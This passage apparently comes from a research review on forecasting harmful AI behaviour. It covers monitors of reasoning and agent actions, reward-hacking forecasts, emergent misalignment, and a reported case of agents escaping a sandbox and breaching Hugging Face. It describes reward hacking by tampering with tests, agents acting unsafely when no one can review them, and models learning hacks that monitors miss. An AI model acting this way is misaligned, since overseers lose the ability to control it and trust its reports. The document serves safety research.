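Johnson and Huo (2026) try to calculate the tipping point from a model's hidden states rather than look for instability. Their paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026.

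The vector B is the average of the hidden states for six phrases chosen to express good content, such as "The Earth is round". The vector D is the same average for six phrases chosen to express bad content. The dot product of two vectors, written B·D for these two, measures how well they match. If the prompt matches D better than B, the formula predicts that bad content will appear straight away.

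If the prompt matches B better, the model starts with good content, which then becomes part of the text that influences what comes next. The good content can itself lead to bad content if B matches D better than it matches itself, so that B·D is greater than B·B. In that case, the predicted number of good steps before the model tips is:

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

The sum runs over the parts P of the conversation so far, T is a scaling constant, and the result is rounded up to a whole number and can't be negative. Earlier messages can therefore make the tipping point come sooner or later. In Johnson and Huo's example, which uses two-dimensional vectors and sets T to 1, adding two messages that lean towards bad content gives an n* of 1, while adding two that lean away from it gives 4.

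Johnson and Huo tested the formula on 18 combinations of a small model and a loaded question, such as whether the Earth is flat. In 16 of them, it correctly predicted whether bad content would come immediately or after a delay. Always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13, and a difference of three cases could easily be due to chance. They report a very low p-value, but it compares the formula with tossing a coin, which is a weak baseline when bad content appeared immediately in most cases.

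The method also handles negation poorly. The sentence "The Earth is not flat" is correct, but its hidden states are close to those for bad content.

Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, criticises the work in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, mainly for reducing a huge system to one tiny component. Xing compares this to explaining a car by studying a spark plug. The component is an attention head, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A real model has many attention heads in every layer, but the formula replaces them all with one. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the theory to many tokens, but still assumes one effective head per layer.

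This objection would matter less if the formula had clearly beaten the simple guess, because a simplified formula can still make good predictions. Xing's other objection, that the formula can't represent safety training, may be more serious. The test used GPT-2 and other models of similar age, with 124 to 410 million parameters, whereas a provider needs to know when a model trained to refuse will stop refusing. Johnson replies that the test models share the basic design of today's leading systems. Johnson and Huo also argue that safety training can delay tipping, or prevent it for particular prompts, but can't remove the underlying competition between good and bad content.

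Johnson and Huo's follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), adds a 12-billion-parameter model and examines 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 real conversations with 19 people who had suffered harm. The best predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of earlier content that was undesirable. Conversation length made no difference, although *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) had attributed tipping within a response to attention spreading more thinly as the text grows.

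The link with earlier undesirable content fits the theory, but it would also appear if some users or topics produced more undesirable replies than others. Everyone in the data had suffered harm, so the sample also has the weakness Boettiger and Hastings described. Most importantly, an early-warning signal has to work before the first undesirable reply, so it can't rely on earlier ones.

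## Do an agent's reasoning and early actions show what it will do later?

A model's reasoning and an agent's early actions both help predict what comes later, but neither is reliable enough to be the only warning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens and may be hidden from the user. An agent also calls tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads each result before choosing its next action. Its record lists these steps in order, often with some reasoning before each one.

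A chatbot asked to break into a former partner's email account may give its first harmful instruction within a few sentences. An agent with a web browser might first look up the partner's date of birth and the name of their dog, then open the login page. Each step gives a monitor something new to examine, and software or a person can intervene between steps. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on four public benchmarks in which agents take 9 to 37 steps per task on average.

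Harmful detail in a reasoning trace may already be a failure if the user can read the trace, but if only the developer can read it, the detail may be an early sign of a harmful answer.

### Riskier reasoning, riskier answers

Models that write more harmful material in their reasoning also tend to give more harmful answers. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 reasoning models 1,128 harmful requests. GPT-4o split each reasoning trace into short passages and labelled the purpose of each, such as working out what the user wants, pointing out that a request breaks a rule, or giving harmful content directly. Risk density, the share of a trace that is directly harmful content, had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the risk of the answers.

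That correlation is between the averages of 19 models, not between individual traces and answers. Suppose one model writes harmful material in 40% of its traces and 60% of its answers, and another does so in 4% of each. The averages rise together, but within each model, harmful traces might lead to harmful answers no more often than harmless traces do. The correlation therefore can't establish whether someone monitoring a single model could predict from its traces which answers will be harmful.

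Gao and colleagues also conclude that risk is concentrated in a "cliff-edge" of a few steps near the end of the trace. If so, a monitor that detects only harmful passages will have little time to raise an alarm before the answer begins. However, the evidence for this is indirect. It comes from a score called trajectory coherence, which was lower in models that gave riskier answers.

The coherence score adds up the risk of all the passages, giving later ones more weight, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if this number exactly matches the risk of the answer on the same scale. Ten passages that all steer the user towards something safe, followed by a completely safe answer, score 0.83. Ten passages that are all harmful, followed by an answer with the second-highest risk grade, score 0.63. The riskier response scores lower even though its harmful content is spread evenly,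 so low coherence does not show that risk comes late. Counting the harmful passages in each part of the trace would test this directly.

### Predicting the answer from unfinished reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. They then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence to predict whether each answer would be safe. Probes on prompts work the same way, but they use the hidden state from before the model begins to reason.

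With the whole trace available, the probe did better than monitors that read the text. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for identifying safe answers from one 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests:

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 69 | 71 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, reading the trace | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Harmfulness classifier, reading the trace | 52 | 52 | 59 |
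| Guessing at the right overall rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |

The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students on a smaller set of 60 cases. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. Judging from interviews afterwards, they seemed to have picked up irrelevant cues from the examples, such as the length of the trace.

A model's written reasoning can mislead because it often includes arguments for both complying and refusing. In one case, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions. However, the probe's advantage is less consistent on other models. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one text classifier scored higher than the probe (61 versus 54) on a measure that covers all thresholds.

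The probe's F1 score rose steadily as the model reasoned, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues judge that reliable prediction takes about half of the trace. In a 4,000-token trace, that would give a monitor about 2,000 tokens of warning before the answer, far more than it gets from the answer's opening words.

The score of 50 may understate how well a probe can predict from the prompt alone, because that probe was trained on complete traces. However, probes trained for early positions also did poorly, with F1 scores falling to between 35 and 40 for distant predictions when they had at most five sentences of reasoning.

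Surprisingly, probes trained on complete traces predicted answers up to 50 sentences ahead better than probes trained for that purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model often settles early on whether to comply, and that later sentences mostly elaborate on the decision. This could be true even if harmful text appears mostly near the end of a trace, since the hidden states might indicate the outcome before the text does.

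The tested models had been fine-tuned for mathematical and scientific reasoning without further safety training, and up to 75% of their answers were unsafe, so the results may not carry over to models that usually refuse. Every request in the test was also harmful, so the test did not measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A model's reasoning can be unsafe when its answer is safe, or the reverse. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mismatch in 15 models, using about 41,000 prompts for each. Two language models scored every reasoning trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if the two scores averaged at least 4 on any principle.

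They call unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer a "leak". In one example, a user asked how to cook poison into food to kill someone, and the model's reasoning went through types of poison, doses and ways to hide the taste before the model refused. An "escape" is safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. When a user asked for recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*, the same model's reasoning sorted ideas into categories that would suit the game, but its answer included assembly steps for makeshift explosives.

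| Model | Unsafe reasoning, safe answer | Harmless reasoning, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero 7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

These are percentages of all prompts, most of which led to no serious violation at either stage. A monitor that reads only the trace will miss unsafe answers that follow harmless reasoning, so for early warning the more important figure is the share of *unsafe answers* that are escapes of this kind. The published averages let us calculate a minimum for that share. For the small DeepSeek model, the highest score of an answer averaged 1.74. The lowest possible score is 1 and every unsafe answer scores at least 4, so at most 0.74 / 3, or about 25%, of the answers can have been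 unsafe. Escapes made up 1.69% of prompts, and therefore at least about 7% of the unsafe answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the minimum is about 2%. The true shares could be much higher.

The same calculation shows that at least 21% of DeepMath-Zero's unsafe traces ended in a safe answer, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every unsafe trace would wrongly predict an unsafe answer at least that often. A provider that shows users the reasoning might still want those alarms.

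Some of the mismatches may be between similar scores that fall on either side of the threshold. A trace that scores 4 and an answer that scores 3.5 count as a leak, although a reader might find them about equally harmful.

### Noticing a risk and acting anyway

An agent's reasoning before an action often shows whether the model has noticed a danger. Models that notice the danger tend to act more safely, but noticing it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off agent records at a safety-critical decision and had 20 models write the next piece of reasoning and the next action. Three language models judged both, grading the reasoning on four levels, from no recognition of the risk to an explicit prediction of its consequences.

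In one scenario, a user has asked the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, but a video editor is still running and may contain unsaved work. In one version, the shutdown happens without a confirmation prompt. An agent recognised that the user could lose data and sent a message advising them to save their work, but did not stop the shutdown. The judges gave its reasoning the highest rating for risk recognition but labelled its action unsafe.

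Across the 1,249 test cases, much depended on whether the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm:

| Models | Unsafe actions, safe way available | Unsafe actions, no safe way |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| Other open models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

These figures include cases in which the model noticed nothing. In cases with no safe way to do the task, frontier models generally acted unsafely less often when they treated the risk as a concern or predicted its consequences in their reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B still acted unsafely about half the time at the highest level of risk recognition.

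The model most often acted unsafely because it did not recognise the risk and did what the user asked. A monitor that searches the reasoning for troubling thoughts would miss these cases. In these tests, the next action was *more* likely to be safe when the model expressed concern. A lack of concern is a warning only if the situation is dangerous, so the monitor has to assess the danger independently.

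When Shang and colleagues changed a scenario so that nobody could review or stop the action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. Safe behaviour under supervision may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent will do unsupervised.

The recognition levels are the least reliable part of the study. When a panel of five judges reached a verdict, it matched the human label only 68% of the time. The test also ends after one action, so it can't show whether an agent that noticed a risk and went ahead would later have corrected itself.

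### Stopping the record before the first unethical step

A monitor can also look for a pattern in the actions themselves. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of 5 to 10 steps each, and half of the records lead to something unethical. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, revises how much each one counts, and discusses how well applicants fit with particular faculty members. Each step looks legitimate, but together they make it easier to select favoured candidates.

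Because none of the steps is openly unethical, a correct alarm counts as early by the benchmark's definition. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1, averaged over five subject areas, for monitors that saw all the steps before the unethical one or only the first 40% of them:

| Monitor | All earlier steps | First 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.91 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 |
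| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, a safety classifier | 0.22 | 0.04 |

A monitor that called every record unethical would get an F1 score of 0.67. A monitor can score below that without being worse than guessing, because one that flags few records and misses many cases also gets a low F1. Still, most of the warning seems to come from the last steps before the unethical one. GPT-5 mini is an exception, but it also generated the records. GPT-4o did better with less evidence, which is hard to explain if signs of a hidden aim build up over time.

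Monitors usually performed worse when they were allowed to reason before answering. The score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.80 to 0.59. When reasoning, Qwen models often checked each step separately, found each one acceptable and missed the overall pattern, or gave too much credit to formal procedures.

*PreAct-Bench* also estimates how well the monitors would do if only 8% of records were unethical. To count as useful, a monitor must miss at most 25% of the unethical records, and at least 70% of its alarms must be correct. None of the seven models compared met both conditions. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. GPT-5.4 missed 31%. It raised no false alarms on the 500 ethical records, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%, which would be too high if unethical records were much rarer than 8%.

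The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with each other only moderately. More importantly, no agent carried out these actions. GPT-5 mini wrote each unethical record around a hidden aim it had been given, so the early steps were bound to serve that aim. The researchers removed telltale phrases such as "frame as", but monitors still did better when individual steps looked more suspicious. A real agent might have no such aim at first and make a harmful choice only when a problem arises. Its early steps would then contain no warning signs.

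### Warning that a task will fail

PrefixGuard uses real records of more than 62,000 agent runs on web browsing, customer service, command-line and other tasks. It predicts whether the agent will fail at the task, not whether it will do something unsafe. After each step, software turns the action and its result into a structured entry and assigns it to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A small neural network keeps a running summary of these events and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a set number of steps or at any time.

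Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold on separate data, so that at most about 10% of successful runs would raise an alarm at any point during the run, and then kept it fixed. This limit applies to whole runs, which keeps false alarms from building up over repeated checks.

| Benchmark | Failure predicted | False alarms | Failures flagged | Average share of run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Within 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
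| WebArena | At any time | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | Within 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| τ²-Bench | At any time | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | Within 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench | At any time | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | Within 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench | At any time | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

The false-alarm rates on new runs stayed close to the allowed level, and the alarms often left time to act. A simpler method that looked for unusual patterns of activity flagged every failure on three of the benchmarks, but only when 4% to 8% of the run was left.

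The last column counts steps back from the end of the run, not from the mistake that caused the failure. In one example, an agent trying to restore a customer's picture messaging triggered an alarm at step 13 of 20. It failed because it never changed the phone's network mode, which it could still have done at step 14, so the alarm was early enough to help. If an agent had instead deleted the customer's data at step 5, an alarm at step 13 would still count as seven steps early, even though it came eight steps after the deletion. For unsafe actions, the lead time has to be counted back from the action itself.

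The monitor may also be recognising difficult tasks. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and TerminalBench has only 89 tasks for more than 34,000 runs. If agents nearly always fail at a task, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as it identifies the task, whatever the agent is doing. Comparing PrefixGuard with a forecast based only on each task's past failure rate would show how much the agent's behaviour adds to the prediction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on new tasks or agents.

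Task failure is also a poor substitute for unsafe behaviour. Huang and colleagues separately checked 359 customer service runs for breaches of five rules, such as a requirement to send refunds only to an approved payment method. They found breaches in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones. A perfect predictor of task failure would therefore have missed more than half of the runs that broke a rule.

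### An alert after the escape and before the breach

In October 2026, OpenAI published a case in which its agents left their sandbox, the closed environment where they were supposed to work, and later breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. When OpenAI later replayed the incident through its monitoring system, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

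The alert came half an hour after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. It is a late detection if the escape counts as the failure, and an early warning if the breach does. A developer that reports it only as an early warning leaves out the escape, a failure that had already happened.

An escape from a sandbox is serious enough to justify stopping the agents. Here the escape came long before the breach, so stopping them promptly could have prevented it, even if nobody could tell that it was coming. Quick detection of a smaller failure may be the most practical kind of early warning for agents, since it is much easier than finding a hidden aim in a series of innocent steps. It works only when a smaller failure comes before the large one, with enough time in between.

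A replay is weaker evidence than a prospective test, in which the monitors run on new work whose outcome is still unknown. OpenAI already knew this incident had ended badly, and choosing cases for that reason can make a warning signal look better than it is, as Boettiger and Hastings cautioned about ecological collapses. Developers who know what happened may also adjust a monitor to catch it, even unintentionally. One incident can't show how often the monitors raise false alarms or how often an escape leads to a breach.

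The replay also doesn't show how staff would respond to an alert. Thirty hours is plenty of time if someone reads the alert, believes it and has the authority to stop the agents, but an alert that arrives at night among hundreds of false ones might wait until the next day or longer. To test the monitors prospectively, OpenAI would have to freeze them and their thresholds, run them on new agents, count every alert, and record how long staff took to respond. Real breaches are probably too rare to provide many cases, so OpenAI could get some of the evidence sooner by staging escapes without telling staff in advance.

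## Does training show signs before the bad behaviour appears?

Training sometimes shows signs before bad behaviour appears, but most of the evidence comes from small experiments in which the researchers already knew what the behaviour would be. Because training changes the network, a sign at one step has to predict what a somewhat different model will do later.

Researchers have tested this most directly on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to write a program and the score depends on passing tests, a program that tampers with the tests can get full marks, and training then makes tampering more likely. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*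 (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model, o3-mini, reward hacking by reading o3-mini's reasoning. But this kind of monitor can only detect hacks that have already happened, and an early warning has to come while hacks are still too rare to see.

### Estimating a hack too rare to observe

A hack that occurs once in a million attempts will rarely show up in a test, but a training run of several million attempts will probably produce and reward it. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure such rates with importance sampling, in which researchers make a rare behaviour more common and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

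Each of its coding problems came with a faulty checker and a hint that revealed the fault. One checker, for example, treated a particular error message as a pass. The researchers fine-tuned an open model, GPT-OSS 20B, on some kinds of exploit and tracked how often it used other kinds. Their estimate of that rate took four steps:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the donor, on problems followed directly by exploiting solutions, with no reasoning in between.
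2. Have the donor reason before it answers. Its reasoning often turns to the exploit, although the training never touched the reasoning itself.
3. Give the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it continue.
4. Count the exploits that follow, weighting each by how likely the model under study was to write that opening itself, relative to the donor.

The researchers could check these estimates, because they also sampled the model up to 64 times per problem without any help:

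| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Observed exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 90 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Over the first three checkpoints, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. A developer who trusted the first estimate would expect no exploits in a million attempts, but the true figure was about 290. The last estimate can exceed 100% because the weights can exceed 1.

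The estimates were too low because the method covers only exploits that start with reasoning about the exploit, and most early exploits did not. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. They looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to end in code that contained an exploit. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of 192 exploits lacked such words. A monitor that checks reasoning for signs of intent would also miss these accidental-looking exploits at the start of training.

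The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each kind of exploit, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The AUROC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. When Claude, rather than the donor, wrote the opening words, the AUROC was 0.27 with two checkpoints and 0.52 with three.

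These results rest on 16 cases, six in which the rate passed 10% and ten in which it did not. Eight of the ten came from training on ordinary data, so the signal mostly had to distinguish a model trained to exploit from one that was not. Of the 60 possible pairs of a positive and a negative case, 48 involve ordinary training. A signal that ranked those 48 correctly and guessed on the other 12 would get 54 out of 60 right on average, which is exactly 0.90. The perfect score is harder to dismiss because it also required ranking the two kinds of exploit that stayed below 10% in the exploit-trained model below the six that did not, which would happen by luck one time in 28. But that comparison includes only two negative cases, and EleutherAI itself calls the result inconclusive.

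The training also differed from the training that causes reward hacking in practice. Fine-tuning showed the model examples of exploits, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has to come across them. EleutherAI's earlier post *Investigating reward hacking* reported that hacking was harder than expected to produce with reinforcement learning. The donor also needs examples of the exploit in question, so the method gives no direct warning of a loophole that nobody has found.

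### A low hacking rate can still mean an early onset

In real reinforcement learning, a model's initial hacking rate is a poor predictor of when hacking will become common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, analysed 325 training runs of two small Qwen models, covering 33 combinations of model, problems and settings. In most runs, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its program but did not show that function, so the model could write its own and pass. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts were hacks.

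A model's initial hacking rate may well help predict when onset occurs, but it isn't enough on its own. The researchers cite earlier work in which the initial rate was informative, yet some of their models with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach onset than models that had hardly hacked at all. Among runs that started from the same model, onset also changed when they altered the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between reruns of the same recipe.

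The arithmetic of the training method, known as GRPO, helps to explain this. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

push = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, of which one is a successful hack and the other 15 fail with equal scores. Training reinforces the hack with a weight of about 3.9. On an easier problem, one attempt is a hack, eight are correct and seven fail. The hack earns the same reward, but it and the eight correct attempts each get a weight of only 0.9. The hacking rate is one in 16 on both problems, yet training reinforces the hack about four times as strongly on the hard one.

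A hack must also occur before training can reinforce it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. This fits another finding from the study, that more attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier.

Once a model stops changing, its failure rate on a set of prompts predicts its failure rate on similar prompts. During training, the model's results affect how it changes next, so a forecast also needs the rate at which failures are growing. As the central hypothesis requires, something other than the observed failure rate matters during training, but it is the training recipe rather than instability.

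Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator of the process. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws attempts and then uses rules learned from real runs to adjust the probabilities, including those for other problems. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then simulated eight recipes for a model with 4 billion, 100 times each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median of five real runs of the larger model from five other real runs gave a higher average error of 23.5%.

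One of the eight recipes lowers both error figures, since its error was zero by either method. Presumably hacking never took over in that case, and the researchers recorded the last step of the run as the onset, as they did whenever this happened. Without that recipe, the simulator's error is still lower, at 12.9% against 26.9%.

The simulator can help a developer choose between training recipes. The researchers used it to select four orderings of the problems, and in real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. However, the smaller model had trained on the same problems with the same loophole, and the researchers already had a way to label its hacks. The simulator predicts when a known hack will spread, but it has not been shown to predict whether a new one will appear.

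### Knowing what the tests miss

A model may be able to recognise a loophole well before it starts using it regularly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call this knowledge PRIME. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, they tested for it while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with exploitable tests. One exploit was to return an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with.

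At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions. For each one, they asked whether it solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass those tests without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers got high grades. The score therefore measures knowledge through the model's answers, but the researchers also looked for the same knowledge in its hidden states.

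The three abilities emerged in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103, and sustained hacking began at about step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before the sustained hacking.

The more important result is that the score added information to the current hacking rate. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and looked at how much hacking there was 20 steps later:

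| Hacking rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than one that had a low score but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time. The central hypothesis calls for this kind of comparison, but with instability as the added signal instead of knowledge.

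The table does not hold the training step constant. Both the score and the hacking rate rise during training, so within each row the high scores probably come from later checkpoints, which are closer to the onset anyway. A forecast based only on the hacking rate and the step number might be nearly as accurate. All 200 checkpoints preceded an onset, so they can't show how often the score would raise a false alarm in runs that never reach an onset. The researchers also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step lead does not come from an alarm fixed in advance.

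A further experiment suggests that false alarms could be common. At about step 180, with hacking at 40%, the researchers switched to a reward that only correct solutions could earn. Hacking fell to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73, so an alarm based on the score would have kept sounding after the model had almost stopped hacking. The alarm would still have pointed to a real risk, because when the researchers brought the faulty tests back, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure a model's ability to hack, and the reward determines whether the model uses that ability.

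The version based on hidden states rose a few steps earlier still. A live monitor could not have used it, because Beigi and colleagues identified the patterns it tracks from the model at step 200, after the hacking had begun. When they removed those patterns, hacking fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding ability barely changed, so the patterns appear to help cause the hacking.

### Does an internal feature rise first?

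Training on a narrow fault can also make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states down into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", normally activates on text in the voice of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

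The feature rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although tests found no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

Each of those percentages belongs to a separate model that had finished its training. The feature appeared at a lower dose of bad data than the misbehaviour did, but this does not establish that it would appear earlier within one training run and so give a warning. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model with 5% bad data was about to turn malicious. The feature was a more sensitive test than the 44 questions used to measure misalignment, and a developer could use it to find contaminated data. It was also more active in a model that had been trained to hack rewards and scored 0% on those questions. That model was already more deceptive on other tests,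 so in this case the feature detected existing misbehaviour that the 44 questions had missed.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured timing within training runs in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They found directions in the hidden states of four models that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten fine-tuning steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction and used this to estimate its rate of misaligned answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its true rate was above 6%.

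The monitor was excellent at detecting dangerous checkpoints, missing 1.8% of them and raising false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. But it gave little early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the onset in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead was zero. This is partly because the researchers trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misalignment, not a future one. Measurements were also ten steps apart, so the monitor could have missed a short lead. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings.

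The monitor also needs recalibrating for some new models. The version with these results missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and missed 16.4% of them after recalibration on that model's data.

Developers may be able to avoid some of this misbehaviour without predicting it, by stopping training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five steps as they learned to write insecure code, and found that on average they had acquired 93% of the skill before any broader misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. But progress on the task can't be used as a warning sign, because models also make progress in harmless training. Finding where to stop still required testing each checkpoint for misalignment.

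### Predictions from the training data

The earliest possible warning would come from the data, before any training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for one in datasets that seem harmless but change a model's preferences. For example, training on text with no apparent connection to pandas makes a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in these datasets.

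The researchers ran the training examples through the original model and averaged the hidden states at the last token. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's hidden states while it answered test questions, as a rough imitation of what training would do. For one Qwen model, the share of answers that named each target was:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
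|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the change, and the fourth is completely wrong. Even the first two may look accurate partly because the researchers tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which multiple is best.

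They also predicted the rate of unsafe answers after training on four other datasets, two of general instructions and two of code. The method predicted an increase for all four, and the rate rose each time, by between 1 and 7 percentage points. Because no dataset left safety unchanged or improved it, this does not test whether the method can tell risky data from safe data. That might be hard, since secure code raised the unsafe rate slightly more than insecure code did.

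The method took at most about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so it could be worth running as a first screen, but a developer could not rely on a reassuring result.

### Training against the alarm

A signal that rises before or during reward hacking can become unreliable if the developer penalises the model whenever the signal rises. Training favours any change that lowers the penalty, whether the model hacks less or hacks in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

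Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and much the same coding loophole as in SimHack. An undetected hack earned 3.5 points. Suppose a monitor makes random errors, catches nine hacks in ten and deducts 3 points for each one it catches. A hack then earns 0.8 points on average, while an honest attempt earns about 1.25, so training should favour honesty. But real monitors make systematic errors. If a monitor always misses one style of hack, that style still earns the full 3.5 points, and training will eventually lead the model to use it.

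The experiments supported this. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. Most runs with the basic versions of the real monitors still ended in hacking. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor would work during training. Four language models used as judges started with similar accuracy, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training.

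Probes on hidden states failed in two stages. First, the model increasingly used hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later, its hidden states shifted, so the probe gave similar text lower scores than before. After that, a low score no longer indicated low risk.

Keeping a second monitor in reserve may not solve the problem. When the model learned to get past one judge, three others that were not used in its training also became much less accurate.

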